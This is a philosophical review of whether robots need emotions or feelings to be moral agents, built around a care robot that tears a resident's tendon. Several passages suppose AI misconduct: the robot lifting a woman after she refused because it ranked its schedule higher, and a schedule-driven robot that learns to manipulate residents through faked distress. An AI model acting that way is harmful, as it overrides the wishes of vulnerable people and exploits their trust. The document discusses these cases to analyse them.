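Even if guilt matters, it is not obvious why a state that only works like guilt would not be enough. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, offers an explanation. Her moral zombies are philosophical zombies that give to charity, insult people and betray them just as we do, but without any remorse. Algorithms resemble them in some of the things they do, and she argues that neither can be moral agents. By sentience she means, at a minimum, the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

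1. A being that feels nothing does not care about anything.
2. If it does not care about anything, it has no values of its own. What people call an AI system's values are items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weights.
3. A fact gives an agent a moral reason only if the agent cares about it because it understands its moral significance. A being without values therefore cannot act for moral reasons.
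4. Autonomy, in the sense relevant to morality, means governing oneself by reasons and values that one can reflect on and endorse. A being that cannot act for moral reasons is therefore not autonomous.
5. Whether agents deserve praise or blame depends on the reasons for which they act. A being that cannot act for moral reasons is therefore not accountable either.

Véliz reaches this sense of autonomy by considering eight that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguishes. She thinks most of them are irrelevant to moral agency. Being able to act without help, for instance, cannot be enough, because tornadoes do that. That leaves self-governance and responsiveness to reasons, and she thinks algorithms have neither. A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction and does not know what aching arms feel like. A killer robot cannot think about the consequences of its actions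 and become a pacifist. A moral zombie might seem to do such things, but she doubts that its goals would be its own. If a woman told it that it was standing on her foot, and it moved, it would be unclear whether her pain was the reason.

On this view, the care robot did not show the woman ill will or indifference. It assigned a higher number to the lifting schedule than to her distress, and people chose those numbers or the training that produced them. Véliz would tell the daughter to blame whoever designed, commissioned and supervised the robot.

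Some of Véliz's supporting claims are weaker than her main one. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that people can only programme it one way or another. Since she wrote that, chatbots have become common, and users often get them to change their answers by arguing with them. She could reply that the argument still does not matter to the chatbot. She also says that we feel no outrage at algorithms because, given their design and input, they could not have acted otherwise. But if determinism is true, neither could a nurse, given her upbringing and the state of her brain, and Véliz says she is leaving free will aside.

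Her argument therefore depends heavily on the first step. Semler in effect denies that step, since she thinks a robot could want something without feeling anything. It is hard to see how either could prove the other wrong by pointing to a robot's behavior.

Making the robot sentient might not be enough. Véliz claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency and suggests that agents may also need moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. A robot that felt pain in its own joints but was indifferent to the woman's pain might still not be accountable.

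Véliz also argues on practical grounds that if people blame algorithms, the humans who build and use them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful. She says that punishing robots would be "mere staging", because locking up a robot does not take away anything it values. The worry about humans escaping blame would apply even if robots deserved some of it. But blaming one party need not mean blaming another less. If an untrained nurse tears a patient's tendon, both she and the home that failed to train her may be at fault. Whether a company could escape blame by using its robot as a scapegoat would depend on the courts and the public.

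### Emotions and living bodies

In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017) bases her doubts on the work of Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the brain chemistry of attachment in mammals. Mammals feel anxious and awful when something threatens them, and they come to feel the same about threats to their young. The pleasure of belonging and the pain of disapproval then help humans absorb social standards. Sharkey argues that current robots cannot feel pain or care about themselves, let alone others, because they have no living bodies. She asks how they could reflect on their actions, change their behaviour and build their own moral framework without guilt or regret.

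In *Should we create artificial moral agents?* (2019), Danaher reconstructs her argument in four steps. He uses "explicit moral agency" in roughly the sense Moor did.

1. Explicit moral agency requires "second personal" emotions, such as empathy, shame, regret and resentment.
2. Only something with a living biological substrate can have these emotions.
3. Robots cannot have a living biological substrate.
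4. Therefore, robots cannot have explicit moral agency.

The first premise is about what morality requires, and the second is about what emotions require. Either could be true without the other. Danaher thinks the biology is a "red herring". Living creatures are complicated biochemical machines, so the question is which of their features produce emotion and whether engineers could reproduce them synthetically. If human emotion depended on something non-physical, biology would not explain it.

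His reconstruction is stricter than what Sharkey wrote. She presents biology as one reason to be sceptical, and many of her claims are about current robots. Every being we know to feel guilt has a living body, which is some evidence that the care robot does not feel guilt, even if no law of nature prevents a robot from feeling it.

According to Danaher, her case rests on the claim that robots cannot be conscious, which he does not try to settle. But part of her question about guilt and regret has an answer that does not depend on consciousness. As in the case of the fire, the robot could use a record of what it had done to handle patients more carefully, without feeling regret. Bertram Malle, whose work Sharkey discusses, thinks a morally competent robot must be able to receive blame and take it into account later. He also thinks it could recognise without emotions that someone has broken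 a norm. It is less clear that a robot without emotions could build its own moral framework, for example by working out that hurting people matters.

Danaher also distinguishes agency from responsibility, and thinks much of the opposition to moral machines comes from assuming that the two go together. He could say that the care robot made a bad ethical decision without deciding whether it is responsible for the injury. Sharkey concludes that it is more responsible to avoid putting robots in situations that demand moral competence. By that standard, the nursing home made the serious mistake before the lift began, when it left a robot alone to decide how to treat a frail woman.

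### Floridi and Sanders on "mind-less morality"

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already separated accountability from responsibility in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They defended a "mind-less morality" in which a moral agent needs no feelings or other mental states. For them, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features that one uses to describe it. At a given level, an agent must meet three criteria:

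- Interactivity: the agent and its surroundings can act on each other. The robot hears the woman and moves her.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its state without anything directly prompting it. The robot's internal clock runs down and it goes to check on her.
- Adaptability: the agent's experience can change the rules by which it changes state. The robot starts lifting her more slowly in the mornings because she has often been stiff then.

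An ordinary motorised hoist is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. An engineer describing a learning robot at the level of its code might say that one fixed learning rule explains all its changes, and at that level the robot is not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders accept that whether the robot counts as adaptable can depend on the level of description.

An agent is a moral agent, in their sense, if its actions can cause moral good or evil. To evaluate it, one sets a threshold on observable quantities. For the care robot, this might be a maximum force on a joint, or a maximum delay after someone says "stop". The agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil if any violates it. The robot violated it when it tore the woman's tendon, which makes it accountable for the injury in their sense, though not necessarily responsible.

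Véliz rejects this distinction because she thinks that identifying a moral agent already means identifying a proper target of praise or blame. Her tornado does not learn from experience, so it is not a counterexample to the three criteria taken together. A better counterexample would be a spam filter that keeps learning from its user and discards a message from the hospital. It could meet all three criteria and do harm, but few people would call it evil. Semler calls accounts like this highly revisionary.

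The definition may still be useful. A safety inspector could use a threshold to decide that a robot needs repair before anyone knew whose fault the accident was. But the definition does not help the daughter decide whom to blame. If she wants that from a theory of moral agency, she may feel that Floridi and Sanders have answered a different question.

### Responsibility without inner states

Gogoshin argues that some robots could be morally responsible without having consciousness or empathy. Like Strawson, Gogoshin starts from the way people actually hold one another responsible, but concludes that this practice requires less of them than philosophers have supposed, namely that they reliably behave as others expect. People who are sensitive to the sting of blame and the pleasure of praise adjust their behaviour accordingly.

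In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives him a motive to keep his word next time. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had not resented it, so the resentment did not make it wrong and may even distract him from the actual reason. People also rarely ask why someone did the right thing, and when they do, the answer is often a rationalisation.

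If holding agents responsible tests and trains only their behaviour, a robot that reliably follows the moral rules of its role will qualify as responsible. Gogoshin thinks people need to be sensitive to approval and disapproval to learn to behave well, but a robot needs only to respond to its programming. Its makers could also have it learn from people's negative reactions. None of this would give the robot moral autonomy, the capacity to be moved directly by moral reasons, but many people may also have little of it.

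On this account, an agent is responsible if it has the capacity to behave reliably within moral norms, and Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break these norms lack that capacity. Oddly, a care robot that injured one patient in ten thousand could therefore be responsible for the injury, but one that injured somebody every day could not. It would be strange to excuse a nurse because she was cruel every day, though this might be a sensible way to treat a defective machine.

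Strawson's example of the trodden hand is also a problem for it. Two men tread on your hand in the same way, and you resent only one of them, because of his attitude. Gogoshin points out that we can only infer attitudes from how people appear, and often get them wrong. That is true, but doctors also infer diseases from symptoms, and they still want to treat the disease. If the daughter learned that a nurse had carried on lifting out of spite, she would care about the spite even though it made no difference to the shoulder.

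Gogoshin grants that robots cannot give victims everything they want from blame, but neither can some people, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder. For such cases, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that look after both the victim and the wrongdoer when the wrongdoer cannot make things right. For the daughter, that might mean a panel that hears her complaint and a fund that pays for her mother's treatment. Researchers can test whether a convincing show of remorse would also help, and some have run experiments on how people blame and punish robots.

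Daniel Tigard takes an intermediate position, using David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. These concern, respectively, an agent's character, its evaluative judgements and its regard for others, and a machine might be responsible in only one of these respects. The care robot could be answerable if it could explain why it had judged the risk of sores more important than the woman's protest, but it would still not be accountable if it had no capacity for regard.

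In the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) holds that responsibility requires awareness of the relevant consequences of one's action and control over it. Gudmunsen argues that consciousness is not required, because people competently judge which non-humans are moral agents without knowing which of them are conscious. The obvious reply is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check, just as people could recognise gold long before they knew which atoms it was made of. Gudmunsen nevertheless agrees that ordinary designed systems are not responsible, because they are not autonomous. By this standard the care robot is probably not to blame, though not because it lacks feeling.

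In 2025, Semler argued that an agent without feelings could be responsible even by demanding standards. To be responsible for the injury, the robot must have acted intentionally, which requires beliefs and intentions. Semler argues that these, like desires, do not require feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, and an intention may just be a plan. She argues that a moral agent does need "access consciousness", which means that information is available to it for reasoning and memory.

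Her view also allows a robot to have an excuse. Suppose the microphone picked up "stop", but a fault kept the word from reaching the system that plans the robot's movements. The robot would then be like a nurse who had not heard. If the word did reach that system and the robot put the schedule first, it overrode the woman's refusal. Someone who thinks of blame as a demand for felt guilt could accept all of this and still say that the robot is not a fit target for blame.

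### The comparison with companies

People already hold companies responsible, although companies do not seem to feel anything. The nursing home is probably a company, and the daughter can blame it, sue it and demand an apology. According to Gogoshin, Christian List thinks a company or an AI system can be responsible if it meets three conditions. It must be able to make normative judgements about its choices and respond to them correctly, get the information it needs for those judgements, and control which option it takes. A compliance department or an ethics committee can help a company meet the first condition, and List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet all three. He does not think this would entitle the system to the protections people have, which he believes depend on consciousness.

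Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have something like guilt, because its internal processes can function as guilt does in a person. Amy Sepinwall argues that companies cannot feel guilt and so are not fit targets of blame. The nursing home might admit fault, compensate the woman and retrain its staff. If that is enough for guilt, a robot that admitted fault, made amends and changed its behaviour might have guilt too. Gudmunsen similarly argues that if we can attribute intentional states to groups based on how they function, we can attribute them to machines on the same basis.

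Semler mentions the obvious reply that a company contains conscious people. The home's managers can be ashamed of what it did, and a fine costs its owners money, whereas the robot contains no people. The comparison shows, at most, that something can be responsible without having feelings of its own, not that blame makes sense where nobody has feelings. Semler allows for moral agents that contain no consciousness, but her argument for them does not rest on companies.

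One could instead treat the robot as part of a group that includes people. Sharkey describes Deborah Johnson's view that an artefact, its designer and its user together form a moral entity that we can evaluate. The daughter could then blame the whole group for her mother's injury, but the robot would not be responsible by itself.

### Facts and purposes

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether a robot can feel guilt and whether emotions need a living body. There is no agreed way to tell whether a robot can feel guilt. It would be easier to find out whether the robot handles patients more gently after a reprimand, or whether manufacturers become careless when the public blames their robots.

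Suppose everyone agreed that the robot feels nothing, that correcting it works, that its apology does not comfort the daughter, and that its makers are as careful as before. They could still disagree about whether it is responsible, because they want responsibility for different purposes. Gogoshin stresses that holding one another responsible gets people to cooperate, and correcting the robot would serve that purpose. Someone who thinks that to blame is to address someone and expect an answer would say that nobody had answered the daughter. Véliz wants to know which people must answer for the harm, so that justice is done and they prevent it from happening again. She would probably regard correcting the robot as maintenance. Strawson did not deny that blame regulates behaviour, but he thought that explaining blame only by its effects left out what it expresses.

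According to Sharkey, Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller deny that there is any "pre-existing right answer" to whether computers are moral agents. They see one group of researchers who want to validate computer modelling, and another who fear that calling computers moral agents will distance people from their responsibility for them. If Johnson and Miller are right, learning more about how a robot works internally will not settle whether it is a moral agent.

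The nursing home can act before this question is answered. Its engineers can correct the robot, its insurer can pay for treatment, and its manager can apologise in person. But the daughter may also want whoever hurt her mother to suffer for it. If the robot feels nothing and every person involved took reasonable care, there may be nobody who deserves to suffer. In an earlier paper, Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for this mismatch between the wish to punish and the lack of anyone to punish. Gogoshin argues that the gap is no reason to worry about robots, because the urge to retaliate is already a morally suspect part of our practices. Retributivists, who think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, would take the gap more seriously.

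## Whether reading and showing emotion is enough

After tearing the woman's tendon, the care robot apologised. Véliz and Sharkey would say that the apology expressed no remorse, because the robot cannot feel sorry. Some philosophers and roboticists think this is the wrong thing to worry about. They would discuss a robot's emotion and morality in terms of what it detects and shows, or how people perceive it, without considering its inner life.

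### What the robot would have to detect and show

On the emotional side, the robot would detect the woman's distress and show concern, for instance by softening its voice. On the moral side, it would detect what matters in the situation, which might include that she has refused, that she cannot get down by herself, and that the only reason to hurry is the schedule. It could show that it had detected this by refusing a nurse's instruction to carry on, protesting if the nurse insisted, or apologising afterwards.

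A machine can detect distress without perceiving it morally. A robot that sells funeral plans might detect that a widow is upset and choose that moment to make its offer. The care robot perceives the situation morally only if it treats the woman's distress as a reason to stop or to help her. Anyone who judges machines by what they perceive must therefore require this sensitivity to reasons, because otherwise the sales robot would also meet the standard.

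People can still think the robot is responding to something it hasn't detected. The daughter might see it as conscientious because it stopped and apologised, when it stopped because its battery was low and it apologises after every interruption.

Brey, in *Should Robots be Equipped with Emotions?*, distinguishes four emotional abilities that a robot might have: recognising emotions, reasoning about them, having emotions that affect its reasoning, and expressing emotions in its behaviour. He considers the first two mostly beneficial and the other two more controversial. If reading and showing emotion are enough, the robot must be able to recognise and express emotions, and probably to reason about them too, since it must work out why the woman is crying. It does not need emotions that affect its reasoning, which would be functional emotions. Brey does not list feeling as a separate ability.

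### Coeckelbergh on the appearance of emotion

In *Moral appearances* (2010), Coeckelbergh starts with robots that only follow rules. Rules conflict, and applying a moral theory to a real case can take an enormous amount of information. He also thinks that emotions help people tell what matters morally. Here he draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for whom an emotion is a kind of judgement that something outside one's control is important for one's own flourishing. A robot without emotions would make no such judgements, so Coeckelbergh thought it would be dangerously like a psychopath. People usually imagine psychopaths as knowing the rules but not caring about them, though the clinical findings are more complicated. He thought nobody should want such robots in the military.

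Real emotions cannot solve the problem for now, since on the standard view present robots cannot have them. Even if engineers built a robot with real emotions, it is unclear how anyone could establish that it had them.

But Coeckelbergh points out that people cannot prove to one another that they have emotions either. In his 2009 paper, he observed that someone who often wondered whether his wife was a robot or his colleague a zombie would seem mad. We blame people and ascribe responsibility to them based on how they appear to us. Even a court that has to decide whether a murderer was responsible cannot inspect his free will, and can only reconstruct the crime and imagine itself in his place. Similarly, people treat their dogs as if they had thoughts and a will of their own. Coeckelbergh called the agency and responsibility we ascribe this way "virtual", and thought that virtual responsibility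 should lead at most to virtual blame and punishment.

If people don't have to prove they have emotions before others accept them as moral, it seems inconsistent to demand proof from robots. Coeckelbergh concluded in 2010 that engineers might one day build "quasi-moral" robots, which would learn to create the appearance of emotions and of being fully moral. Such robots could take part in our social and moral life.

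This may not remove the danger he started from. If a rule-following robot is dangerous because it misses what matters, looking concerned doesn't make it safer, and people will be less careful around it. The problem remains if "appearance" means only a face and a voice during one encounter. But it could also mean everything that anyone could observe about the robot over several years, including what it does when a resident goes rigid and says nothing. The robot could then keep up the appearance only by noticing such residents and treating them well. That robot would be safe, but mainly because of how it acted rather than how concerned it looked.

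The comparison with people also has a weakness. The court cannot look into the murderer's mind, but it treats his appearance and conduct as evidence of what he was thinking. A diary showing that he had planned the murder for months might change the verdict. Coeckelbergh can allow for this, since he says that some reconstructions are more adequate than others. But it is hard to explain what makes one more adequate unless it comes closer to what the man was really thinking.

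Expressions are also better evidence of emotion in people than in robots. A person's wince usually comes from pain, as we know from having similar bodies and wincing ourselves. A robot winces because it was designed or trained to, and it might do so with or without any inner state. To illustrate how little behaviour can reveal, Scheutz's *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* describes two robots that drive along a wall and look the same from outside. One has a component that detects the wall and keeps the robot at a constant distance from it. The other has no such component, and follows the wall only because one process drives it forward while another turns it away from obstacles. The difference would show if engineers wanted a light to come on during wall-following, which would be trivial to add to the first robot and harder to add to the second.

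Two care robots could show the same concern even if only one had an internal state that functioned as concern. A lack of expression is also weak evidence that a machine has no such state, since researchers have found emotion-like states in language models that change what the model does without showing in its text.

Coeckelbergh might reply that he never meant appearance to be evidence of an inner state, because he leaves open what the robot really is. But his point that nobody can check the inner state applies better to feeling than to functional emotion, since engineers can change a variable inside the robot and see what happens. If they find that its concerned voice is unconnected to how it moves its arms, residents should stop relying on the voice, however sincere it sounds.

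### Damiano and Dumouchel on affective coordination

Coeckelbergh looks for a robot's emotions in how people perceive it, while Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, look for them in the interaction between robot and person. They think the question "Can robots have emotions?" assumes that an emotion is private and belongs to an individual. They think robots probably can't have emotions in that sense, and would ask instead whether robots can coordinate affectively with humans.

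Affective coordination, as they use the term, is the process through which people settle how they are disposed to act towards one another. In game-theoretic models of coordination, the players already share some interests, and the models leave out whom each player wants to play with. In life, people often have to settle that first. Suppose a new nurse smiles at the woman, who relaxes a little. The nurse notices and slows down, and the woman holds out her arm. Neither decided to trust the other, and they might not be able to say which gesture mattered, but each has partly determined what the other is willing to do.

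Damiano and Dumouchel define emotions as the moments that stand out in this process, such as a sudden reversal or a point where the two people settle. Being sad is then a relational property, like being taller than someone, although nobody else needs to be the sadness's cause or object. Expression also comes before emotion. In the example, the warmth between the two women would result from their exchange of smiles and gestures.

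They think some robots can already do part of this. Engineers have tried to give robots internal models of human or animal emotional systems, which is extremely difficult. Engineers have also built robots that only display emotions, which people do not find very believable. A newer approach, the "affective loop", aims for an exchange in which the robot adjusts its expressions to the user's and the user becomes increasingly involved. The most advanced of these robots recognise emotions and also generate states of their own, which engineers may have invented. These robots do more than recognise and express emotions, because something like an emotion also affects what they do.

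A common objection is that robots are only puppets. Someone can become attached to a doll, but the doll cannot return the affection. Damiano and Dumouchel accept that robots are objects and that designers borrow ideas from puppetry. They reply that a robot, unlike a stuffed toy, can respond to a person's expressions in ways that change how the person, and sometimes the robot, is disposed to act. They concede that these exchanges are still narrow and rigid, but regard them as a new kind of relationship rather than a poor copy of a human one.

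Their question can be investigated by experiment, one robot at a time, which is an advantage. They admit that their definition conflicts with ordinary usage, but see this as a strength, because everyday ideas are not a good guide to physics either. The daughter, however, is asking a different question. She wants to know whether the robot is sorry, and learning that it coordinates well with her mother will not tell her. One of the two has argued elsewhere that "sincerity is consistency". By that standard, the robot's apology would be sincere if it handled her mother gently from then on. The daughter might be glad of the gentleness and still think it did not answer her question.

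Coordination is also not enough for morality. A con man and his victim may coordinate very well. If the robot looks hurt and the woman therefore gives in to a lift she does not want, the two have coordinated, but the robot has still treated her badly. Damiano and Dumouchel do not claim otherwise. They argue that affective relations with robots can be authentic, not that robots are moral agents.

### Reading and faking emotion without caring

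The con man is a problem for the view that reading and showing emotion are enough for morality, because he has to be good at both. A care robot whose only goal was to keep to the schedule might learn that one resident gives in when the robot's voice trembles and another when it mentions her grandchildren. It would recognise emotions, reason about them and express them, and use all three abilities against the people in its care.

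This robot acts wrongly and is not moved by moral reasons, so the three abilities are not enough for either good conduct or moral motivation. The problem is its goal, so the example does not show that the robot lacks a feeling. Engineers could give it a goal that depended on the residents' welfare and wishes. Semler and Véliz disagree about whether that would have to involve any feeling.

In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter suggest what an emotional expression should be connected to. They start from the widely held idea that emotional expressions are appeals to other people to do something. Crying is an appeal for support, shouting for people to back off, and a guilty look for forgiveness. Díaz and Blatter argue that we can have reason to respond even if the expression isn't genuine, meaning that whoever shows the emotion doesn't have it. If a robot frowns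 before it attacks the nearest person, you should back away when it frowns, whether or not it is angry. Nor is it always enough that the expression is genuine. A child who throws a tantrum because he cannot have sweets for dinner is really angry, but his parents should probably not give him the sweets.

In their view, what matters is whether certain features that typically go with an emotion are present, including feelings, a tendency to act in a certain way, an evaluation of the situation, and the desires or concerns that led to the emotion. They add that an intention to manipulate may be a reason not to respond.

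The woman would have reason to trust the robot's concerned voice if the robot also slowed its arms and gave the schedule a lower priority. She would have some reason to trust it again after an apology if its apologies reliably led to gentler handling. But a robot that works this way does more than read and show emotion. It has a state that changes what it does, which is at least close to Brey's category of emotions that affect reasoning. Answering the con-man objection may therefore require adding functional emotion, or something that has the same effects, but it doesn't require adding feeling, at least as far as the woman's safety is concerned. Feeling may matter much more to whether anyone has a moral reason to comfort a robot that looks sad.

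### Whether emotional robots deceive people

Even if the robot's apologies lead to gentler handling, the woman may believe that it feels sorry for her. Robert and Linda Sparrow, writing about robots in aged care, argued that people who feel loved or cared for by a robot do so because they think it has properties it lacks. According to Damiano and Dumouchel, Sherry Turkle wants to exclude such robots from our relationships.

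In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh splits this objection into three claims: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He rejects the first claim because he thinks intending requires consciousness, which present robots lack. Their designers may intend to create an illusion, but usually to make communication easier. People already accept some deliberate illusions, such as the talking bears and rabbits in films for young children.

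Critics who call a robot's emotions unreal may mean that the emotions do not come from a living body. Coeckelbergh grants that they are artificial but asks why this should matter if people enjoy the exchange. Many of us, he points out, get emotionally involved with characters in films and games. The critics may also mean that the robot's emotions do not express an inner self. Coeckelbergh replies that the ideal of expressing one's true self is modern and Romantic, and that some Eastern traditions do not assume that such a self exists.

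The claim about pretending rests on what the Sparrows call "a duty to see the world as it is". They consider it a minor moral failure to mistake a machine for something that cares. Coeckelbergh draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience, to reply that we have no access to the world apart from how it appears to us. The robot appears as a machine in a laboratory and perhaps as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to count only one of these appearances as real. He also thinks it can be paternalistic for philosophers to tell contented users that they are under an illusion. He suggests asking whether emotional responses are appropriate to the situation rather than whether they are authentic.

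His comparison with films is not very convincing. Parents know that rabbits cannot talk, their children will find out, and the film requires nothing of them. A resident with dementia may never find out that her robot has no feelings, and she may act on the belief that it does, for example by renewing an expensive contract so that the robot will not be lonely. Learning that the robot appears differently in different contexts would not help her much, because whether it will miss her when the contract ends does not depend on the context.

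How harmful the illusion is seems to depend on what people do because of it. The woman has relied on something false if she takes the apology to mean that someone is sorry, but not if she takes it to mean that the robot will handle her more gently and it then does. Coeckelbergh agrees with the Sparrows that using a robot to reduce human contact in elderly care is a moral problem. He also advises that designers who want people's trust should avoid robots that those people will find deceptive. In *Artificial companions*, he argues that people will not feel empathy for a robot unless it mirrors human vulnerability, but he sympathises with the worry that such mirroring is deceptive.

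Damiano and Dumouchel fear that a general condemnation would rule out robots that improve the social skills of children with special needs, and that engineers would probably ignore it and carry on without help from ethicists. They would prefer to assess robots case by case, during the design stage. They also argue that critics who call a robot's suffering fake cannot object when customers act out violence on it, because by the same reasoning the violence is fake. But someone who believes that a robot feels nothing can still object to the violence, for instance because of how it might affect the person who enjoys it.

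The deception objection is about robots showing emotions they don't have. A robot could recognise the woman's distress, reason about it and stop the lift without showing any emotion, so it wouldn't be pretending to feel anything.

### Scheutz's affect dilemma

A robot that shows no emotion can also do harm. Matthias Scheutz discusses almost the same case, in which a robot is helping an elderly woman out of bed and she shows that she is in pain. The robot does not need to show empathy to get the job done, but if it shows none, she may think it does not care, because people often take a lack of expression as indifference. If the robot had registered her pain and slowed down, she would be mistaken, but her feelings would still be hurt.

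Designers could make the robot display emotions it doesn't have. If the display goes wrong, people find it confusing or upsetting. If it works, they may form emotional bonds with a machine that cannot return them. Scheutz has argued that this happens even with the Roomba, a simple robot vacuum cleaner. Someone could deliberately exploit these bonds, but the bonds can do harm even if nobody exploits them.

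Designers could instead try to give the robot genuine emotions. Misunderstandings might then hurt both the person and the robot, and even if everything went well, there would be a new kind of machine that could suffer. There are moral reasons both for and against giving machines emotions, a conflict Scheutz calls the affect dilemma. The dilemma goes beyond deception, because a robot that had the emotions it showed would not be deceiving anyone about them.

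Scheutz thinks that developing genuine emotions is the lesser evil, partly because emotions are useful. They let an agent quickly judge a situation as good or bad, so it can make a good enough decision when it has no time to work out the best one. This might help with ethical decisions too, and a robot with negative states might avoid actions that brought them on. However, Scheutz says emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions. A robot could reach them by reasoning alone, and some of its emotions might conflict with the interests of others. He also expects that sufficiently complex machines will develop states like guilt even if nobody designs them to.

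Scheutz also argues that a robot with emotions could return people's attachment. He acknowledges that this would risk suffering in machines to reduce suffering in humans. That looks like a bad trade in a nursing home. If the robot really suffers when a resident shouts at it, the home has one more being to protect, and the manufacturer may have sold thousands like it. It is also unclear whether the residents would be much safer, since people who have emotions exploit one another too.

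The choice may also be less stark than Scheutz suggests. The robot could say in an even voice that it has noticed she is in pain and has stopped because she asked. She would know that it had not ignored her, without it pretending to feel anything. Some residents would still find it cold, and others would grow fond of it anyway, as people do with robot vacuum cleaners. But a robot that responded this way might do less harm than one that stayed silent or one that winced.

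Such a robot would still need to recognise emotions. Scheutz accepts that a machine can recognise an emotional face without having emotions, although he thinks it will ultimately need some of its own to respond appropriately. His dilemma is therefore mainly about expressing and having emotions, and is not an objection to recognising or reasoning about them.

### Morality without emotional display

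The robot with the even voice shows that it has understood a moral reason without showing emotion. It is less clear how far a robot could perceive and express morality if it neither recognised nor showed emotion.

A care robot could detect some wrongs without recognising anyone's emotions. If a nurse told it to copy a resident's bank details, or to record a dose of medicine nobody had given, it could tell what was wrong from the records. But lifting a resident can be cruel partly because she is frightened or in pain, and if she says nothing, her face and posture may be the only signs. So Tomczak's claim that rules are not enough without an understanding of emotions seems too strong for cases like the bank details, though a robot that could handle only such cases would be a poor carer.

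Refusing probably needs emotion less than any other way of expressing a moral judgement. Scheutz reports experiments in which robots worked in teams with people and could refuse commands that did not advance the team's goal. The people accepted this, partly because the robots gave reasons and partly because the robots' voices could express emotion. It is hard to tell from his summary how well the reasons alone would have worked.

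Protesting usually involves showing that one minds, but the robot could still tell the nurse that the woman has refused, and that it will inform the manager if the lift goes ahead. An apology is the hardest to separate from emotion. Railway companies use recorded announcements to apologise for delays, and few passengers feel that anyone has apologised to them. The robot could do better by describing the injury, admitting that it should have stopped, and saying what it will do differently. The daughter might object that this is not an apology because it lacks remorse. But if remorse has to be felt, a trembling voice would not supply it either, so the robot with the even voice is no worse off than one that sounds upset.

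The emotional side can also exist without the moral side. Paro, a robotic seal, and Keepon, a small dancing robot, show simple emotional behaviour, and nobody expects them to know right from wrong. So neither side requires the other, although they overlap when an act is wrong because it distresses someone.

Someone who accepts the deception objection can therefore still want robots that detect moral reasons and act on them. Some of the machine ethicists in Poulsen and colleagues hold a view like this. They want machines to do more than prevent harm, but they do not want ethical robots to have emotions, and they mention the problem of very young or elderly people coming to think that robots have feelings for them.

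A further question is whether people would accept an unemotional robot as moral. *The rise of robot ethics* proposes to study the moral competences that people expect of one another, because they will expect at least some of these from any robot they are willing to form a social relationship with. Residents might well expect warmth from a robot that lifts them out of bed, but not from software that checks their prescriptions. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) cites evidence that people give robots more moral consideration if they hear that the robots can feel. But this concerns how people think they should treat a robot, and they might trust an unemotional robot's refusals just as much as an emotional one's.

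## What brain injury, psychopathy and autism show about emotion and morality

Philosophers who think a machine would need emotions to be moral often point to people whose emotions are impaired, as Coeckelbergh did when he likened rule-following robots to psychopaths. Researchers can't remove all of a person's emotions to see what happens to their morality, but they can study people with brain injuries, psychopathy or autism, each of which may affect some part of emotional life. They can also try to change healthy people's emotions for a few minutes.

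### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reviews several decades of research on people with damage there. One of them, known as EVR, was a responsible man before he had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. Afterwards he became too disorganised to keep a job, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, divorced, began a short-lived relationship with a disreputable partner, and had to move in with his parents. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly all the standard tests of intelligence, language and attention. Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described his case in 1985 and called his condition "acquired sociopathy".

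Damasio later explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. He proposed that when people consider an option, the brain brings back some of the bodily reaction they had to similar outcomes in the past, and this steers them away from bad choices. Patients like EVR can describe the likely outcome but don't have the reaction.

Damasio's colleagues tested this with a card game. Players draw from four decks, two that make money in the long run and two that lose it, and the payoffs are too complicated to track consciously. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid the bad decks, and they start to sweat slightly before drawing from them. The patients did not sweat beforehand and kept drawing from the bad decks. The hypothesis predicts this result, but there are other explanations. Patients with the same damage are also inconsistent about which foods or colours they prefer, so they may have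 a more general problem keeping track of what things are worth to them. The game is also about the player's own money, and EVR mostly ruined his own life, so neither is much evidence about morality.

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested moral judgement directly in six patients who had suffered damage on both sides of this region as adults, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and twelve healthy people. All six had abnormally weak sweat responses to emotional pictures. A clinician who did not know the hypothesis rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired.

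Everyone then judged 50 short scenarios. Some were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In the 21 "personal" ones, the harm was more direct, as in pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The three groups gave similar answers to the impersonal dilemmas. The patients differed on 13 of the personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a number of people. All 13 divided the other participants. The odds that a patient would approve of the harm were 4.7 times those for a healthy participant and 5.4 times those for someone with brain damage elsewhere. These figures are imprecise because there were only six patients, but the patients approved more often than either comparison group on all 13 dilemmas.

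In the other eight personal scenarios, the harm had little or no justification. One asked about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every patient rejected the harm in all eight.

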